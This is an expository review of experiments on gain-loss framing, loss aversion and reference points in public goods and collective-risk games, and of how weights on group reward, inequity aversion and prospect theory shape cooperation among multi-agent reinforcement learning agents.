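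In *Preferences and perceptions in Provision and Maintenance public goods* (Gächter, Kölle and Quercia, 2022), groups of four players had 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, for a return of 0.4 per token. An agent with the median parameters would contribute nothing in the give game and leave everything in the pool in the take game, though the return is barely above the 0.398 threshold for leaving tokens there. In a one-off game with about 700 online participants in the United States, people instead contributed more when giving (52% of their tokens) than they left in the pool when taking (39%). The figures in an earlier experiment with British students were 41% and 30%.

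Gächter and colleagues also asked each person how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others. In the online sample, 80% of people in the give game contributed more when others did, compared with 67% in the take game. The share who contributed nothing, regardless of what the others did, was 8% in the give game and 17% in the take game.

The researchers attribute much of this to how kind an action seems. New participants rated contributions of 10 or 20 tokens as kinder in the give game than in the take game, and contributions of nothing as less kind, so people who return kindness have more of it to respond to in the give game. Misunderstanding the game explains less. More people in the give game failed to see that a selfish player should contribute nothing when the others contribute everything (14%, against 6% in the take game), but the difference in cooperation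 remained after controlling for these errors. The researchers left loss aversion for later research, so it may have affected behavior in the take game without being strong enough to reverse the result.

An older study, *Warm-Glow versus Cold-Prickle* (Andreoni, 1994), found a larger effect from a different change of wording. Groups of five students divided 60 tokens between a private and a group investment. A private token earned its owner one cent, and a group token earned every member half a cent. The instructions came in two versions with identical payoffs. The positive version described how investing in the group helped the others. In the negative version, students received 120 units automatically in each round, and the instructions described how each private investment reduced the others' earnings.

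Each version had 40 students, who played ten rounds in changing groups. They contributed 34% of their tokens in the positive version and 16% in the negative one. By the last round, contributions had fallen to 21% and 1%, and 90% of students in the negative version contributed nothing.

Loss aversion about one's own money doesn't explain this well, because students in both versions had a fresh budget to divide. The versions differed in whether the students' choice seemed to create a gain or a loss for others. If students had minded causing a loss more than they enjoyed causing an equal gain, they would have contributed more in the negative version. Andreoni concludes that people enjoy doing a good deed more than avoiding a bad one.

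The two manipulations are easy to confuse, and Cartwright (2016), in *A comment on framing effects in linear public good games*, argues that they should be kept separate. Cartwright and Ramalingam (2019), in *Framing effects in public good games*, varied them independently and found that neither changed average group contributions. The unchanged average hid more extreme individual choices in the take version, with more free-riding but also somewhat higher contributions from other people.

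### Gain and loss wording

In *Gain-Loss Frames and Cooperation in Two-Person Social Dilemmas* (1997), De Dreu and McCusker used loss aversion to predict opposite responses of this kind. They avoided the give-take comparison because giving to a pool is a loss for the individual but a gain for the group, and because giving and taking carry different norms. Instead, they told some students they would start with no points and win up to 22, and told others they would start with 22 and lose some or all of them.

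In one game, players got 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected, while a lone defector got 4 and a lone cooperator got 0. The loss version subtracted 4 from every payoff, so no outcome was a gain. Loss aversion then magnifies all the differences between outcomes. This gives someone who cares only about their own points a stronger reason to defect, but gives someone who also values the other player's points a stronger reason to cooperate.

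With a linear value function, this magnification affects an agent that chooses somewhat at random, as many learning agents do, but not one that always picks the action with the higher value. Suppose an agent picks each action with a probability proportional to e^value. In the gain version, a selfish agent defects 73% of the time, because defecting is worth 1 point more. In the loss version, with λ = 2.25, it defects 90% of the time. An agent that values both players' points equally cooperates 88% of the time in the gain version and 99% in the loss version.

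People moved in the same directions. In the first experiment, De Dreu and McCusker sorted students by how they had divided points in an earlier task. In the other two, they gave students a motive by basing their lottery tickets on both players' points, on their own points, or on the difference. The table shows the share of cooperative choices in the gain version and then in the loss version:

| Experiment | Cooperative motive | Individual motive | Competitive motive |
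|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dutch students, sorted by motive | 53% → 75% | 39% → 14% | 17% → 20% |
| 2. Dutch students, motive set by payment | 72% → 89% | 47% → 27% | 13% → 20% |
| 3. American students, motive set by payment | 68% → 85% | 30% → 12% | 23% → 13% |

The rise among cooperative students in the first experiment was only marginally significant, with nine students in each version. The theory also predicted less cooperation from competitive students facing losses, but their cooperation did not change significantly in any of the three experiments. De Dreu and McCusker suggest that these students already cooperated too little for a further drop to show.

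In the first two experiments, the wording didn't change what students expected the other player to do, so those expectations don't seem to explain the results. However, De Dreu and McCusker acknowledge that they didn't measure loss aversion. Losses might instead have made people think harder about their goals, which would fit earlier research showing that people take longer to decide when facing losses.

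Their account could also explain why previous studies disagreed. Of 18 studies they reviewed, eight found less cooperation under losses, four found more and six found no difference. Seven of the eight used instructions that stressed the player's own outcomes, while all six that found no difference used neutral instructions. This pattern is suggestive, but the researchers inferred some of the players' motives from details such as whether they had met beforehand. One of the four studies that found more cooperation had also told players to compete, whereas the theory predicts less cooperation in that case.

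Later experiments have not settled how losses affect cooperation on average. In three studies reported in *Differences in cooperation between social dilemmas of gain and loss*, Sun, Guo and colleagues found less cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas over losses than over gains. *Framing Prisoners and Chickens* found no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, and suggests that it is unclear whether cooperating or defecting is the risky choice in that game. The results may differ because the mix of participants' motives varied between samples.

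Losses seem to make people more generous when they alone control the division. A meta-analysis of 33 studies, *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, found that people dividing a loss with a passive partner treated the partner better than people dividing a gain. Partners who could reject the division also demanded more when it involved a loss. Both results are consistent with each side giving losses extra weight, but neither game involves a public goods dilemma.

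The best support for separate accounts comes from an experiment that used no loss wording. Buso, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *Testing isomorphic invariance across social dilemma games*, gave two groups of people the same payoff table but described it differently. One description listed the options and their payoffs, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The other gave each player 240 tokens to invest in a joint project. In the two-player version, choosing full cooperation over full defection cost a player 24 tokens, whatever the other player did. The project description split this cost into 240 tokens paid out and 216 returned.

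People cooperated less under the project description. A loss-averse agent would too, if the description led it to count the full 240 tokens as a loss rather than just the net cost of 24. Buso and colleagues mention such a perceived loss as one possible reason. Another is that people may feel entitled to tokens they have been given. Participants also expected others to cooperate less under this description, which could have made them cooperate less themselves.

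### When the group needs enough contributors

Loss aversion can affect choices more in threshold games, where one contribution can decide whether everyone gets a prize. *Framing Effects in Public Goods* (Iturbe-Ormaetxe, Ponti and colleagues, 2008) used groups of three students, with a threshold of one, two or three contributors depending on the round. Contributing had a random cost of up to 55 pesetas. In the gain version, students won 50 pesetas if their group met the threshold, and paid the cost if they contributed. In the loss version, they lost 50 pesetas if their group missed the threshold, and received a bonus equal to the cost if they did not contribute.

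Suppose all three must contribute, the cost is 20, and a student thinks there is a 50% chance that both of the others will. In the gain version, contributing gives an equal chance of gaining 30 or losing 20, and not contributing yields 0. A student with λ = 2.25 and no other distortions compares an expected gain of 15 with a weighted loss of 22.5 and doesn't contribute. In the loss version, contributing gives an equal chance of losing nothing or 50, and not contributing means a sure loss of 30. No outcome is now a gain, so λ cancels out. The student compares an expected loss of 25 with the sure loss of 30 and contributes.

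The 144 students in the experiment contributed at these rates:

| Contributors needed | Gain version | Loss version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 36% | 28% |
| 2 of 3 | 39% | 46% |
| 3 of 3 | 31% | 58% |

Loss aversion predicts the direction of the large difference in the last row, but beliefs may account for much of it. When all three had to contribute, students expected both of the others to do so 55% of the time in the loss version and 29% of the time in the gain version. After controlling for other factors, the researchers estimated that students who believed their contribution would be decisive contributed 43% of the time, compared with 10% for those who did not.

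The first row is harder to interpret. In 2008, the researchers' main prediction was that the loss version would produce more contributions at every threshold, and they described the low threshold as the exception. The abstract of the published version, *Framing effects in public goods* (Iturbe-Ormaetxe, Ponti and colleagues, 2011), presents the reversal as a prediction of prospect theory. Both claims can be correct for different parameters. When only one contributor is needed, strong loss aversion favours the loss version, while weak loss aversion combined with probability weighting can favour the gain version. Because prospect theory allows either result, observing one of them gives it little support.

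The 2008 estimates also suggest that loss aversion was weak. The estimate of λ was 1.29, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.88 to 1.70, which includes 1, the value for no loss aversion. The estimated probability weights had the opposite shape to Tversky and Kahneman's, and the fitted model predicted no contributions when all three contributions were needed, although students contributed in 31% and 58% of cases. With λ = 1.29 and the linear value function behind that estimate, the two lines in the four-agent game would be at multipliers of 5.2 and 3.1 instead of 10.05 and 1.59. At a multiplier of 2, an agent used to contributing would then stop.

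Other threshold experiments suggest the opposite of the last two rows. Cartwright, Stepanova and Xue, in *Impulse balance and framing effects in threshold public good games*, tried to explain why groups seem more likely to provide the good when giving than when taking. They used *impulse balance theory*, in which people adjust towards the choice that would have been better last time, and the results of their own experiment fitted its predictions well.

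### The collective-risk dilemma

In the *collective-risk dilemma*, a group that misses its target may lose all its remaining money. Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the game in 2008 as a model of climate negotiations. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the design. Six players start with €40 each and pay €0, €2 or €4 into a fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches €120, everyone keeps what they haven't paid. If it falls short, they lose that remainder with 90%, 50% or 10% probability, depending on the version.

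Five of ten groups reached the target at 90% risk, one of ten at 50%, and none at 10%. An equal share of the target is €20 each. Suppose a player is sure that the other five will pay their shares, so that the choice is between losing €20 for certain and risking all €40. With the 1992 parameters and the starting €40 as the reference point, the size of each loss is:

| Risk | Average loss from refusing (paying costs 20) | Value lost by refusing (paying loses 14.0) |
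|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 4.4 |
| 50% | 20 | 11.7 |
| 90% | 36 | 19.9 |

The last column leaves out λ because it would multiply both sides equally. At 50% risk, a risk-neutral player is indifferent and the prospect-theory player gambles. At 90% risk, both pay. The prospect-theory player pays only when the risk exceeds about 64%. This is because the value curve for losses is convex, which makes losing €40 less than twice as bad as losing €20, and because probability weighting gives a likely loss less weight than its actual probability.

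A different reference point changes this a great deal:

| Player | Pays if the risk is above |
|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 50% |
| Prospect theory, counting from €40 | 64% |
| Prospect theory, counting from zero | 29% |
| Prospect theory, counting from €20 | 21% |

If a player's reference point is zero, the €20 left after paying is a sure gain, which the player prefers to a gamble on €40. A player whose reference point is €20 treats the fair share as already spent, so refusing to pay risks a €20 loss for a €20 gain. The loss-aversion coefficient λ affects the choice only in this case.

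The groups' results fit a reference point of €40 better than lower ones, which predict that players would pay at 50% risk. But the results don't show that people follow prospect theory. At 50% risk, a risk-neutral player is indifferent between paying and refusing, so even slight doubt that the others will pay makes refusing the better choice.

Doubt about whether the others will pay could also explain the failures at 90% risk, and prospect theory makes a sizeable difference to how much doubt is needed. Suppose the other five players either pay their full €100 between them or pay so little that the group is certain to miss the target. A risk-neutral player should pay if there is at least an 11% chance that the others will. A prospect-theory player whose reference point is €40 needs about a 35% chance, because paying into a fund that fails also brings the player close to losing everything.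 *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* notes that most groups that failed at high risk did so by a small margin. Their members had given up nearly half their money and still faced the full risk of losing the rest.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports a later experiment in which groups almost always avoided a dangerous threshold when they knew its location, even if they were unsure how much damage crossing it would do. When the location was uncertain, cooperation collapsed. A player who can't tell whether the next contribution will be decisive has much less reason to make it, whatever the reference point.

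Evolutionary models of the game offer little evidence on loss aversion. In *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, players' strategies respond to what others have already paid, but each player's success depends on an average payoff that gives losses no extra weight. Adding λ to such a model would have a limited effect if players measured outcomes from their starting money. Every change would then be a loss, so with a linear value function λ would multiply all the differences between strategies by the same number. Players who copy more successful strategies would do so more consistently, but the same strategies would succeed. Loss aversion can change which strategies succeed only if some outcomes are above the reference point and others are below it.

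### Reference points for artificial agents

People come to an experiment with a reference point, which experimenters can only try to shift. An artificial agent has no reference point until someone specifies one or specifies how the agent should learn one. The next table gives the lowest multiplier at which the agent contributes in the earlier four-agent game with separate accounts.

| Reference point | If nobody else contributes | If the other three contribute |
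|---|---|---|
| Zero in both accounts | 4 | 5.5 |
| The starting 4 coins, and zero shared payoff | 10.05 | 13.8 |
| The outcome when everyone contributes | 2.2 | 1.6 |

If a programmer passes raw rewards through the value function, the reference point is zero. No payoff in this game is negative, so the agent never experiences a loss, and λ has no effect. An agent labelled loss-averse, with λ set to 2.25, would behave no differently. If the reference point is instead the agent's starting coins, every contribution is a private loss, and the agent refuses to contribute at any multiplier that creates a dilemma.

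An agent that takes universal contribution as its reference point becomes a conditional cooperator. At a multiplier of 2, it contributes if at least two of the others do and keeps its coins otherwise. Each additional coin lost hurts less than the one before, so when the shared payoff is already far below the 8 coins the agent expected, losing 2 more matters less to it than gaining 4 private coins. With four such agents, universal contribution and universal keeping are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt.

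With a learned baseline, such as the average of recent rewards, the reference point depends on the agent's history. Subtracting a fixed number from the rewards doesn't change which policy is best for an ordinary agent, but it can if the program then applies a curve with a kink at zero. At a multiplier of 2, an agent that has long played in a contributing group has baselines of 8 shared coins and no private ones, so it continues to contribute. After a long period of everyone keeping their coins, its baselines are zero shared coins and 4 private ones, so it continues to keep its coins. The designer writes the averaging rule, but the agent's early partners strongly affect the reference point. The designer can influence this by choosing the initial baseline and how quickly it changes.

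Past income works differently as a reference point if the agent remembers only its total. An agent that measures gains and losses against the 8 coins it earned in the previous round still keeps its coins in a single round, because that reference point protects cooperation only when the others can punish free-riding later. For loss aversion to protect cooperation within a round, the designer has to store a separate reference point for each payoff.

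Other agents' income is the worst reference point for cooperation. Suppose an agent values the difference between its total payoff and the average payoff of the other three. All four receive the same share of the pool, so the multiplier cancels out of the comparison. If the agent contributes, it ends up level with the others or behind them. Keeping its coins improves its relative position by 4 coins, so that it ends up level or ahead. It therefore keeps its coins at every multiplier, including those above 4, where contributing would have made it richer. De Dreu and McCusker's competitive students had the same goal, because their lottery tickets depended on beating the other player.

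## The weight on private and group reward

Other agents' income makes a poor reference point for an agent that wants to be ahead, but a designer can also add that income to the reward, as something the agent wants more of. The agent then maximises

(1 − w) × own payoff + w × average payoff of the group,

where the designer chooses the weight w. At w = 0 the agent is selfish, and at w = 1 it cares only about the group reward.

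### The threshold for a linear mix

In the four-agent game, contributing costs an agent 2 coins and raises the group's total by 4, so the average rises by 1. The agent contributes when w × 1 is more than (1 − w) × 2, which means when w is above 2/3. In general, its own payoff falls by c(1 − f/n) and the average rises by c(f − 1)/n, so it contributes when

w > (n − f) / (n − 1).

The endowment and the number of other contributors both cancel out. Regardless of what the others do, an agent above the threshold contributes and an agent below it keeps its coins. Applying an increasing value function to the mixed reward doesn't change these choices, for the same reason it didn't for selfish agents.

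*Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Durugkar, Liebman and Stone, 2020) gives a condition for any game of this kind. The weight on the shared reward must exceed the agent's private gain from defecting divided by the sum of that gain and the resulting loss of shared reward. Here the gain is 2 and the loss is 1, so the weight must exceed 2/3.

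A weight on the agent's own share of the pool works differently. If the weights on its shared and private payoffs add up to 1, the earlier threshold of n/f becomes n/(n + f), which also happens to be 2/3 in the running example. At other multipliers the two designs differ:

| Multiplier (four agents) | Weight needed on the group's average payoff | Weight needed on the agent's own share |
|---|---|---|
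| 0.5 | No weight is enough | 0.89 |
| 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.57 |

At a multiplier of 0.5, contributing makes the group poorer, so an agent that cares about the group never contributes. But an agent that just prefers coins in the pool to coins it keeps may still contribute.

Papers express the same threshold in different units. If the designer uses the group's total reward instead of its average, the threshold in the running example falls from 2/3 to 1/3. In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) add a fraction of the group's total payoff to the agent's own full payoff. The smallest fraction that makes the best outcome an equilibrium is (1 − f/n)/(f − 1), or 0.5 here. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) have each agent keep a share s of its reward and divide the rest equally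 among the others. With a single multiplier, full contribution requires s to be below f/n, which is again 0.5.

A larger group can raise or lower the threshold. With a multiplier of 2, ten agents need a w of 0.89. If the multiplier instead grows with the group, so that each coin always returns half a coin to its contributor, ten agents need a w of only 0.56.

### Prosocial agents in stag hunts

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, gave agents a weighted sum of their own payoff and their partner's. With stag hunt payoffs of 4, 2 and 0, and weights of 1 − a on the agent's own payoff and a on its partner's, the cooperation threshold becomes (1 − a)/2. An agent that weights both equally needs to be only 25% sure that its partner will hunt stag. Joining a partner who hunts stag counts for more because it raises the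 partner's payoff from 0 to 4, while a partner who hunts hare gets 2 either way.

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that making either agent more prosocial widens the range of starting beliefs from which the pair learns to hunt stag. In their simulations of the one-step game, making one agent prosocial helped the pair almost as much as making both prosocial.

The result carried over only partly to larger groups. With five agents on a star network, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that everyone hunted stag. When every agent was linked to every other, a single prosocial agent had little influence. In a "weak-link" game, where the group's lowest effort determines the project's success, coordination stayed poor even when all five agents were prosocial.

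Learning also depended on what agents found by accident. In one grid game, agents could pick young plants for 1 point or wait for ripe ones, which gave both agents 2. Agents playing randomly often picked ripe plants, so one prosocial agent was enough to help. In another game, the stag chased the nearest agent, who usually touched it alone and was penalised. Even a prosocial agent then learned to avoid the stag, so having only one made little difference.

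### Inequity aversion and social value orientation

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) used a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed for people. The formula takes the agent's own payoff and subtracts E (roughly, envy) times the average amount by which others are ahead of the agent, and G (roughly, guilt) times the average amount by which the agent is ahead of others.

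In the running example, if the other three contribute, an agent that keeps its coins ends up with 10, which is 4 more than each of the others. If it contributes, everyone gets 8. It therefore contributes if 8 is more than 10 − 4G, so G must be above 0.5. If one of the others keeps, G must be above 0.75 + E/2. If nobody else contributes, the agent keeps its coins however high G is. Inequity aversion therefore turns the game into a kind of stag hunt, in which a single keeper can change everyone else's best choice.

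Fehr and Schmidt argued that people mind being behind more than being ahead, which Hughes and colleagues describe as being "loss averse in social comparisons". This closely resembles loss aversion in prospect theory, with the partner's income as the reference point. For an agent with one partner, another coin of its own is worth 1 + E when it is behind and 1 − G when it is ahead. With E = 0.8 and G = 0.2, the ratio of the two is 2.25, the classic value of λ.

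But envy, the part that resembles loss aversion, makes contributing less attractive whenever someone else keeps. Contributions come instead from guilt, which has no counterpart in prospect theory, where being further above the reference point is always better. If E is at least as large as G, an agent facing one keeper contributes only if G is above 1.5. An agent with that much guilt would throw away its own coins rather than stay ahead of everyone.

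Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in two video-game dilemmas. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a river. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if agents pick too many. Agents could also give up 1 point to fine another agent 50. Guilt worked best in Cleanup, where two of the five agents did most of the cleaning. Envy worked best in Harvest, where one envious agent could deter overpicking by fining the others, although the fines cancelled much of the group's gain. Delaying the inequity signal removed the benefit, which suggests that the signal helped mainly by penalising agents early for behaviour that would do harm later.

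In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave each agent a target for the ratio of others' average reward to its own, expressed as an angle. A target of 45° means equal rewards, and 90° means all reward goes to the others. The agent loses reward in proportion to the difference between the actual angle and its target.

A 45° target has the same weakness as inequity aversion, because everyone keeping their coins is as equal as everyone contributing. In the running example, an agent with a 90° target contributes whatever the others do if the penalty is more than about 0.14 coins per degree. Changing the unit of reward changes the size of the penalty but not the angle.

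McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, which played in groups of five. An equality score of 1 means all agents earned the same.

| Population | Harvest: total return | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: total return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
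| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

In the all-altruist populations, most agents served the group while a few collected the rewards. McKee and colleagues credit diversity with avoiding this split. However, they did not train a uniform population at 75°, so the large gain in Cleanup could come from the angle rather than the mixture. At 45°, where they trained both uniform and diverse populations, the differences in return were small.

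### Sums and products

A linear sum is the same no matter which agent gets the coins. *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman, 2021) likewise found that fully social agents sometimes let one agent collect all the rewards, while agents with some selfishness did not allow this.

*Nash welfare*, the product of everyone's payoffs or its nth root, penalises such outcomes. In the running example, the product is 4,096 if everyone contributes, 2,160 with one keeper and 256 if everyone keeps. An agent that maximises the product alone always contributes, as does one that maximises the sum alone. The two differ when the agent also cares about itself. Suppose it maximises

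(own payoff)^(1 − w) × (nth root of the product)^w.

The weight it needs now depends on the others:

| Others who contribute | Linear sum: w above | Product: w above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

With w = 0.7, the linear agent always contributes. The product agent contributes if at least one other agent does, but not alone, because falling from 4 coins to 2 when no one else contributes is a much larger proportional loss than falling from 10 to 8 when everyone else does. If it thinks the others will either all contribute or all keep, it needs to be just over 55% sure that they will contribute before it does too. A product therefore makes the agent's choice depend on what it expects from the others, which a linear weight avoids here, but it also gives some protection against contributing alone.

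When welfare is measured by a product or another non-linear function, it matters whether rewards are averaged over time before or after the function is applied. If two agents take turns receiving 8 coins and nothing, the product and the minimum are zero in every round, yet each agent averages 4 coins. For this reason, Ivanov and colleagues apply the welfare measure to long-run returns. In their experiments, agents that maximised the minimum performed well only with this approach.

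Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, built a family of rewards that includes both the sum and the product. The agent raises each payoff to a power, adds the results with weights, and takes the matching root. A power of 1 gives the linear sum, and powers approaching 0 give the weighted product. (The paper describes agents with a power of 0 as ignoring inequality, but in its formula that is true of a power of 1.)

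Wei and colleagues then varied the weight and the power separately in a two-agent Cleanup. Putting more weight on the partner's reward increased the total amount of cleaning. Lowering the power from 1 to −0.2 didn't significantly change the total, but it divided the cleaning and the apples more equally. In a harder version, where cleaning failed half the time, both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs, but in none of the ten runs with agents that maximised the average reward. The total cleaning was about the same (0.30 against 0.28), but the agents that shared the cleaning collected about 70% more reward.

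*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) shows that a group can earn a high total reward and still divide it very unequally. The most productive agents in its Cleanup experiments added the others' true rewards to their own. Five of them collected 1,530 apples, but the poorest earned nothing and two did 96% of the cleaning. A group of inequity-averse agents collected about 12% fewer apples but shared the work and the apples almost equally. Its Nash welfare was 270, compared with 70 for the more productive group.

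### Selfish partners and unequal weights

An agent with a linear weight above 2/3 cooperates whatever its partners do, which makes its cooperation stable but also makes it easy to exploit. A lone contributor ends each round with 2 coins while its three selfish partners have 6. Two contributors end with 4 each, the same as if nobody had contributed, and contributors come out ahead only when there are at least three. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that partners may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma, and advise playing selfishly in a stag hunt if the partner won't adapt. Hughes and colleagues found that their guilty agents were also exploitable, and sustained cooperation only when the whole group was guilty.

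In a repeated game, a smaller weight may protect cooperation better. An agent with w above 2/3 can't credibly threaten to stop contributing, because it prefers to contribute even after others defect. An agent below the threshold can. If all four play grim trigger, contributing is worthwhile when

δ ≥ (2 − 3w) / (6 − 3w).

The minimum δ falls from 0.33 for selfish agents to 0.11 at w = 0.5. A moderate weight therefore makes agents cooperate more readily without removing the punishment that deters free-riders.

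When agents have different owners, choosing the weights becomes another public goods game. If the other three agents have weights above 2/3, an owner who wants coins can gain 2 per round by setting their own agent's weight to zero, and the same is true for every owner. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, point out that it may not be rational for independent agents to adopt built-in concern for others. They propose that agents sign a contract to exchange fixed shares of their actual rewards. If all four agents keep just under half of their own rewards, contributing becomes the dominant choice and each still ends with 8 coins. Someone must enforce the contract, but it doesn't need to specify any actions.

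When weights differ within a group, their average is a poor guide to how many agents contribute. Four agents with w = 0.7 all contribute and four with w = 0.6 all keep, but a group with two agents at 1 and two at 0 has two contributors even though its average is only 0.5. Giving agents different weights can help if they have different roles. *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is about how to choose each agent's weights, gives an example where two agents should take up positions a certain distance apart. The best common weights give a team return of −1.5625, and suitable individual weights give −1.5. Swapping those individual weights between the agents gives −1.75, so the gain comes from matching weights to roles, not just from having different weights.

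Durugkar and colleagues also found that unequal weights worked best. In one experiment, four predators had to surround their prey, and each predator's reward mixed success at the shared task with a preference for a particular way of moving. The best weights on the shared task were between 0.09 and 0.35, and the predators caught the prey more than twice as fast as under the strongest baseline. Most of the preferred policies could themselves catch the prey, so following them often served the shared goal. Keeping coins in a public goods game never does, so this result isn't evidence that selfishness helps there.

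### Errors in the group reward

If a linear agent measures the group's average payoff with random error that averages out to zero, its best choice stays the same, although the noise may slow its learning. A consistent error in how strongly the measure responds to contributions can change that choice. An agent with w = 0.75 still contributes if its measure picks up only 70% of the true change in the group's average, but not if it picks up 60%.

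Inequity aversion is more fragile because it penalizes leads and deficits separately. Suppose everyone contributes, but the agent misreads each partner's payoff by 2 coins, too high or too low with equal chance. It now sees inequality where there is none, which lowers its utility by E + G on average. If it kept its coins, it would still see itself ahead of everyone, so the errors would not change its average guilt. The minimum G at which it contributes therefore rises from 0.5 to 2/3 + E/3.

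Mohamed and colleagues tested agents that never see each other's rewards. Each agent learns a model that predicts its own reward, then uses it to estimate the others' rewards from what it observes them doing. These agents learned to cooperate in Cleanup, in a harvesting game, and in a game where some agents must lose reward to pull a lever so that others can leave. In the harvesting game, however, agents with access to the true rewards collected more.

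Inequity-averse agents stopped cooperating when they could see only the area around them. They estimated current rewards as accurately as before, but their estimates of how well each agent would do in future misled them about who was ahead. Agents that simply valued others' gains, and used the estimates only to adjust their policy updates, continued to cooperate.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (2026) bounds how much damage errors can do when a program learns each agent's reward from preferences. If each learned reward is off by at most ε, no agent can gain more than 2nε/(1 − δ) by deviating from the equilibrium the program finds. With four agents, δ = 0.9 and an error of 0.01 coins, that is 0.8 coins over the whole game. The method also assumes that improvements for one agent don't harm the overall objective. The agents' own payoffs in a public goods game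 violate this assumption, so a designer couldn't use them unchanged as their rewards.

A designer can also learn the group part of the reward. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) ranked 500 randomly played games by how well the group withstood a sudden loss of apples, then fitted a reward function to the ranking. Some agents trained on this reward alone preserved the apples by hardly eating any. Adding each agent's own consumption to the reward corrected this. Two agents trained on the combined reward ate the last apple in 13.2% of games, a lower share than under any baseline. With four agents on a larger map, this happened in 6 of 50 games, compared with 25 for agents trained on their own consumption alone.

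Besides the mixture, the success depended on the researchers choosing the best of 27 configurations and designing by hand the game features it used.

### Weight compared with curvature

In a single round, a weight on the group reward makes contributing the better choice, which a curve over total payoff can't do. An exponent on the shared payoff can also do this, but only for suitable units and endowments. The threshold for a linear weight doesn't depend on units or endowments. If the multiplier is random, the agent needs to know only its average.

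In other games, weights and curves can have the same effect on cooperation. In the stag hunt, equal weights on both payoffs give a threshold of 0.25, the same as β = 2. However, the risk-seeking agent with β = 2 would also take bad bets that don't involve its partner, while the prosocial agent with equal weights stays risk-neutral about lotteries over its own coins. In the repeated public goods game, w = 0.13 lowers the minimum patience as much as applying β = 0.5 to each round.

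The weight also has a more consistent effect than risk aversion when agents doubt each other. At δ = 0.5, risk aversion slightly raised how confident an agent must be that the others are playing grim trigger before it cooperates, from 50% to 54%. A weight of 0.5 on the group reward lowers that threshold to 12.5%, so the weight makes cooperation easier both to start and to maintain.

Learning agents in more complex games can respond just as sharply to the weight. In one of Willis and colleagues' seven-agent games, the group's average reward rose from 295 to 540 when the share of reward that agents kept fell from 0.33 to 0.29. Reducing the share further brought no improvement. A designer may therefore have to find the threshold by experiment and set the weight on group reward somewhat above it, since a weight slightly below it may achieve very little.

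## Learning algorithms built on prospect theory

A designer can apply prospect theory to each reward a learning agent receives, to its prediction errors, to the distribution of its returns over whole games, or to the learned values it compares when it picks an action. The same loss aversion can produce different behaviour depending on where the designer applies it.

### Four places for loss aversion

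In a stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 2 and 0, an agent with λ = 2.25 and no other distortions hunts stag only if its partner is likely enough to do the same. The table shows the probability required.

| What the agent applies loss aversion to | Cooperation threshold |
|---|---|
| Each reward, counting from zero | 0.50 |
| Each reward, counting from 2 coins | 0.69 |
| Its prediction errors | 0.69 |
| The total from ten hunts, counting from 20 coins | 0.55 |
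| The learned average payoff of each action | 0.50 |

A prediction error is the reward an agent receives minus the reward it expected. An ordinary learner moves its estimate a small step towards each new reward. A loss-averse learner takes a step 2.25 times as large when the error is negative, so its estimate of the reward for hunting stag settles below the true average. The agent's own expectation serves as the reference point, so the designer doesn't have to choose one.

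Judging ten hunts together makes the agent more willing to hunt stag, because good hunts offset bad ones and the total seldom falls far below 20. If the partner hunts stag 60% of the time, an agent that judges each hunt separately chooses hare, while one that judges the total chooses stag. In the last row, loss aversion has no effect because the agent applies it after averaging the outcomes. To apply loss aversion when it chooses, an agent has to keep the possible outcomes separate until then.

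### From sampled games to a better policy

Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to combine the 1992 theory with reinforcement learning. They applied it to the whole return and tested it on traffic signals. Their method needs only sampled returns, and with the 1992 parameters it works like this:

1. Play several games with the current policy and record the returns. Suppose four games leave a contributor with 2, 4, 6 and 8 coins.
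2. Sort the returns and subtract the reference point. Counting from 4 coins, the changes are −2, 0, 2 and 4.
3. Weight each change by its rank. The best gain gets w(1/4) = 0.29, and the next gets w(2/4) − w(1/4) = 0.13. Losses start from the worst, which also gets 0.29.
4. Apply the value function, which turns the changes into −4.14, 0, 1.84 and 3.39.
5. Multiply the values by the weights and add them up. The result is 0.01.

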